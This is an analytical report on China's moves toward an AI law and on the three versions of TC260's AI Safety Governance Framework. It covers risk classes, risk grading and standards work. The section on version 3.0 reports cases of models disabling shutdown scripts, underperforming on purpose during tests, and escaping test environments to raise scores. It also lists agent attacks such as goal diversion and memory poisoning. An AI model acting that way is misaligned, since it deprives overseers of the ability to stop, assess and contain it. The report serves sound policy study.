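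The NDRC has since become the most vocal supporter of an AI law. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the legislative process for "the AI Law", the technology news site TMTPost reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-technology department, said China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported the remarks and noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

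The NDRC cannot pass laws, and its main job in AI policy is to get more people to use the technology. Its prominence and the phrase "healthy development" suggest that the law will promote AI as much as restrain it. Wang said at the same briefing that there had been several AI security incidents around the world that year, and that Chinese models had helped to deal with one of them. Wang asked countries to cooperate on reporting vulnerabilities, warning of risks and responding to them, according to Sina Finance. These incidents are a more likely reason for the NDRC's hurry than a speech from the year before.

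Scholars wrote the full drafts that foreign readers sometimes mistake for China's AI law, and none is a government bill. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law in 2023, another led by the China University of Political Science and Law followed in 2024, and Zhejiang University scholars added a version in October 2026. The official drafters can draw on ideas in these texts, but the texts don't indicate which ones the drafters will choose.

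Not all Chinese legal scholars think a general law is urgent. Zhi wants legislators to keep passing rules for separate fields and to write a unified law once they understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules well enough. He expects them to spend the next three to five years on data rights, liability, and putting safety assessments and algorithm registration into law that ranks above ministry regulations. This last change would strengthen safety supervision more than the Cybersecurity Law article has, because companies already have to go through both procedures. Dai Xin of Peking University thinks the law should concentrate on a framework for who decides what, a question the 2024 plenum left open.

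Provinces and cities are writing their own AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Xinhua's magazine Liaowang, describes these laws as exploratory steps toward national rules on AI safety supervision. This is the trial-first approach that Shen Chunyao described after the plenum.

On 6 November 2026, three days after the NDRC's statement, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctica, and revised the Water Law. The only AI decision listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was to ratify an agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Standing Committee usually reads a bill three times, at sessions about two months apart, so even a bill submitted in December would probably not become law before spring 2027.

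## TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024 to 2026

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has not had to wait for a law to issue its AI Safety Governance Framework. It has released a version every September since 2024, at the CAC's annual Cybersecurity Week. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024, seven months before the Politburo session, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Readers can compare the versions to see what TC260 already wanted before Xi's speech at the session and what it added afterwards.

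### Risks, countermeasures and governance

Each version of the framework lists the risks of AI, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and adds governance measures for regulators, companies, industry associations and the public. Each also includes safety advice for those who build, deploy and use AI.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides AI risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or stolen model parameters. Application risks come from its use, and range from leaked office secrets to propaganda campaigns. They also include the risk that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. TC260 wants developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training. It wants providers to remove features people could abuse, and to trace who ends up using a system. To govern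 this risk, it proposes tiered management, with tests that depend on the level of risk.

Other risks are paired with much weaker countermeasures. TC260 already warned in version 1.0 that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The only technical countermeasure it listed against this was that AI systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls would help operators stop a faulty system in a power station, but it is hard to see how they would stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

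The framework is not binding, and some of its more ambitious proposals have had little visible effect. In version 1.0, for example, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning power exceeds a threshold, which it did not specify. This would have given regulators a list of the most capable models. Registration today still depends on whether a company offers a service to the public, not on how capable its model is.

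TC260 also uses *anquan* in its widest sense. In both versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework, the list of AI safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software.

### From a future danger to reported incidents

TC260 attributed the 2025 revision to technical progress "beyond expectation". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) mentions two examples from the preface: models that reason better, and small, capable open models that are cheap to deploy. TC260 also added a third class, "derivative" risks, for effects on society as a whole, such as falling demand for labour and pressure on electricity, land and water.

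In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) called version 2.0 of the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 warned that flaws in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could use one to train "malicious models". It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

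On weapons, too, TC260 improved its description of the risk more than its response. It acknowledged in 2.0 that models often learn the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from broad training data, and that search tools can add to this knowledge. But one of its main countermeasures was still to exclude sensitive data from training, in nearly the same words as in 1.0. If models learn some of this from ordinary scientific text, filtering can remove only part of it.

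The other large addition in 2.0 was a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. An appendix calls for human control at critical stages, with people making the final decision, and TC260 suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" because the aim had grown from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control. Jiang took the quote from a commentary on the website of the CAC, which was unlikely to publish criticism of the framework.

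TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is mostly about agents. It has a separate appendix on managing their risks, which takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version. In the main text TC260 divides those risks into four groups:

- An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its credentials.
- It may misunderstand its task, or someone may divert it to another goal.
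- The tools and services it calls may be compromised.
- Its memory may be wrong, poisoned or stolen.

Robots have their own list, which includes injuries to people and one machine's failure spreading through a group.

TC260 also changed how it writes about loss of control. In 1.0, loss of control came last among the ethical risks, as a possible future risk. In 3.0, TC260 lists deception of testers and refusal of instructions among the safety risks of models, and cites industry reports of actual cases. It notes that some models disabled shutdown scripts so that they could keep working, some performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, and others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

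In the preface, TC260 also warns about AI that improves itself. It sees signs that models are learning and optimising on their own in a way that speeds up their development, and says people should watch whether the speed and direction of this progress exceed what humans can foresee and control. It also wants research on common rules for catastrophic risks, but it still calls innovation the first priority, as it did in 2024.

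### How the grading works

In version 1.0, TC260 asked for AI systems to be graded but did not say how. In 2.0, it introduced three grading factors: the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence, and the scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five resulting levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 kept the three factors in 3.0 and wants countermeasures to match the level.

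In an invented example, the first version of an AI system suggests ambulance routes to a human dispatcher in one county. The setting is serious because lives depend on it, but the system decides little and serves few people, so a regulator might give it a middle risk level. The company then lets the system send ambulances by itself, which should raise its grade for intelligence if that factor covers how much a system decides alone. When a whole province adopts it, its scale of use also rises, and the system probably belongs in one of the top two levels. The same underlying model could stay at the lowest level if it were used to plan menus for the hospital canteen.

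The regulator would then match the safeguards to the level. For the canteen, a notice that AI wrote the menu might be enough. For the ambulances, TC260 already advises being able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The levels given here are guesses, since TC260 expects each sector's regulator to adapt the system to its own field, and a health regulator might assign different ones.

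This scheme suits products that people already use. It fits less well with the incidents TC260 describes in 3.0, some of which happened during testing. A powerful model under test has no customers and no application setting, so it could score low on two of the three factors even while escaping its test environment.

### Looking for the session in the text

Version 3.0 appears to show the session's influence. Under principle 1.5, TC260 calls for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The last three are the systems Xi asked for in April 2025.

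But TC260's wording is closer to Xi's speech of July 2026 than to his April 2025 remarks. The speech, as Xinhua quoted it, lists the same four items in the same order, and the words that follow, on misuse and on keeping AI under human control, also match. In April 2025 Xi had put laws in a separate clause, alongside policies, norms and ethical guidelines. TC260 also took its guiding principle for 3.0, on strengthening risk awareness and ensuring safety and control, from one of the four proposals in the 2026 speech. The April formula therefore seems to have reached the framework through that speech, which Xi gave eight weeks before TC260 published 3.0.

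| Idea | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Politburo readout, April 2025 | Closest match for the wording of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, warning and response | Track risks, share information and prepare for emergencies; no mention of early warning | All three systems | Xi's speech of July 2026, word for word |
| Human control | Users in key sectors should keep AI under human control | AI should be "controllable" | Xi's speech of July 2026, word for word |
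| Global governance | Build broad consensus on a global system | Coordinate strategies, rules and standards, and agree on a framework soon | The April 2025 readout, almost word for word |
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | None named | Framework 2.0, which added derivative risks |
| Grading | Proposed, without levels | Not mentioned | Framework 2.0 |

Principle 1.4, on global governance, is stronger evidence of the session's influence. In it, TC260 repeats Xi's request to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to reach a widely accepted global framework soon. But TC260 may have taken this language from a later text, because the principle also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China first proposed in July 2025. The passage concerns diplomacy, so it contains no steps for Chinese developers to take.

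If the speech had redirected TC260's work, the change should be easiest to see in 2.0, which came out less than five months later. Its main additions were open-weight models, weapons knowledge, jobs and the five risk levels, none of which appears in the readout. The new principle on loss of control is closer to Xi's language. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained it with the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable", but that slogan dates from at least 2018. The accounts of 2.0 by Jiang, SESEC and Geopolitechs mention assessment systems, shared risk databases and emergency switches, but not Xi's three systems as a set. An omission from a summary proves little, though China Daily, a state newspaper, would have had reason to point out a new formula from the general secretary.

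TC260 gave other reasons for its work. The official announcement of 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, cites rapid technical change and the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that China launched in October 2023. TC260 had already written 1.0 to carry out that initiative, and cited the initiative again for 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement on Xinhua's website. Citing the initiative is partly a formality, but it means that the framework's stated origin predates the April 2025 session by eighteen months.

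TC260's draft map of standards from January 2025 is stronger evidence that the work was already under way. By then, the committee had moved from listing risks to planning its work, before the Politburo met that April.

Some of the language may even have passed from TC260 up to Xi. In 2026 he spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", using the same Chinese word for "secondary" (衍生) that TC260 had used for its third class of risk ten months earlier. Alternatively, both may have taken it from a common source.

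### What companies have to do

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 issued a guideline on emergency response. AI Safety in China describes a procedure in which a company classifies an incident by type, grades it at one of four severity levels, and responds accordingly. These severity levels are separate from the framework's five risk levels, which apply to a system before anything goes wrong. The ambulance system could be near the top of the risk scale and still have a minor incident, such as a two-minute outage at night.

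The guideline is the most concrete result so far in any of the three areas Xi named. The session probably did not start the work on it, because the CAC had already announced plans for emergency response standards in August 2024, and TC260 asked for emergency plans and drills in Framework 1.0 a month later. The session may have helped officials finish the guideline sooner, but there is no public timetable to check this against.

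Ten days after publishing version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. It later made agents one of six priorities for AI safety standards in its 2026 work plan. In a report on agent security, TC260 proposed eight standards and gave priority to six of them for the next one to two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also covers limits on autonomy and human intervention. AI Plus is another reason for TC260's interest in agents, as the government has issued separate opinions on agents to carry out that plan. The newsletter Sinocism has translated these opinions.

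Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States has done with its voluntary guide, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. Their case depends partly on whether TC260 is writing mainly as diplomacy for foreigners or to guide Chinese regulators and companies on coming rules. On balance, they judged the audience to be mainly domestic. TC260 released 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors, and domestic standards had followed 1.0. The official English translation and the references to the Global AI Governance Initiative suggest a foreign audience, but the agent standards since then support Sheehan and Singer's judgment. By the time of 3.0, the framework also had more of a diplomatic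 purpose, as Xi was about to meet Donald Trump and the two countries were preparing talks on AI.

Labelling is the best example of a recommendation quickly becoming a requirement. In version 1.0, TC260 asked for visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content, and within a year companies had to add them. This is weaker evidence of the framework's influence, because the CAC published its draft labelling rules only days after 1.0 and must have been preparing both together. Labelling is also part of controlling online content, the area where China has regulated most readily. Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and doubt that this will change. Regulation has not followed as quickly for the dangers that TC260 added later. An issue of AI Safety in China reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control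 as a medium-to-low priority for governance. The regulator's interest may be growing, since the newsletter reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

A company that ignores 3.0 therefore breaks no law. Other rules still require it to register a public generative AI service with the CAC, assess the service's safety and label its output. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies, and thinks that following it will help companies win users' trust. The full Chinese interview, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), also mentions forbidden conduct in downloading and using open-source models. These prohibitions are also only advice until a regulator adopts them.

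Regulators would also need tests. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster's news service, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft 3.0, describes a system with three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components, and for how well a model's safety guardrails work.
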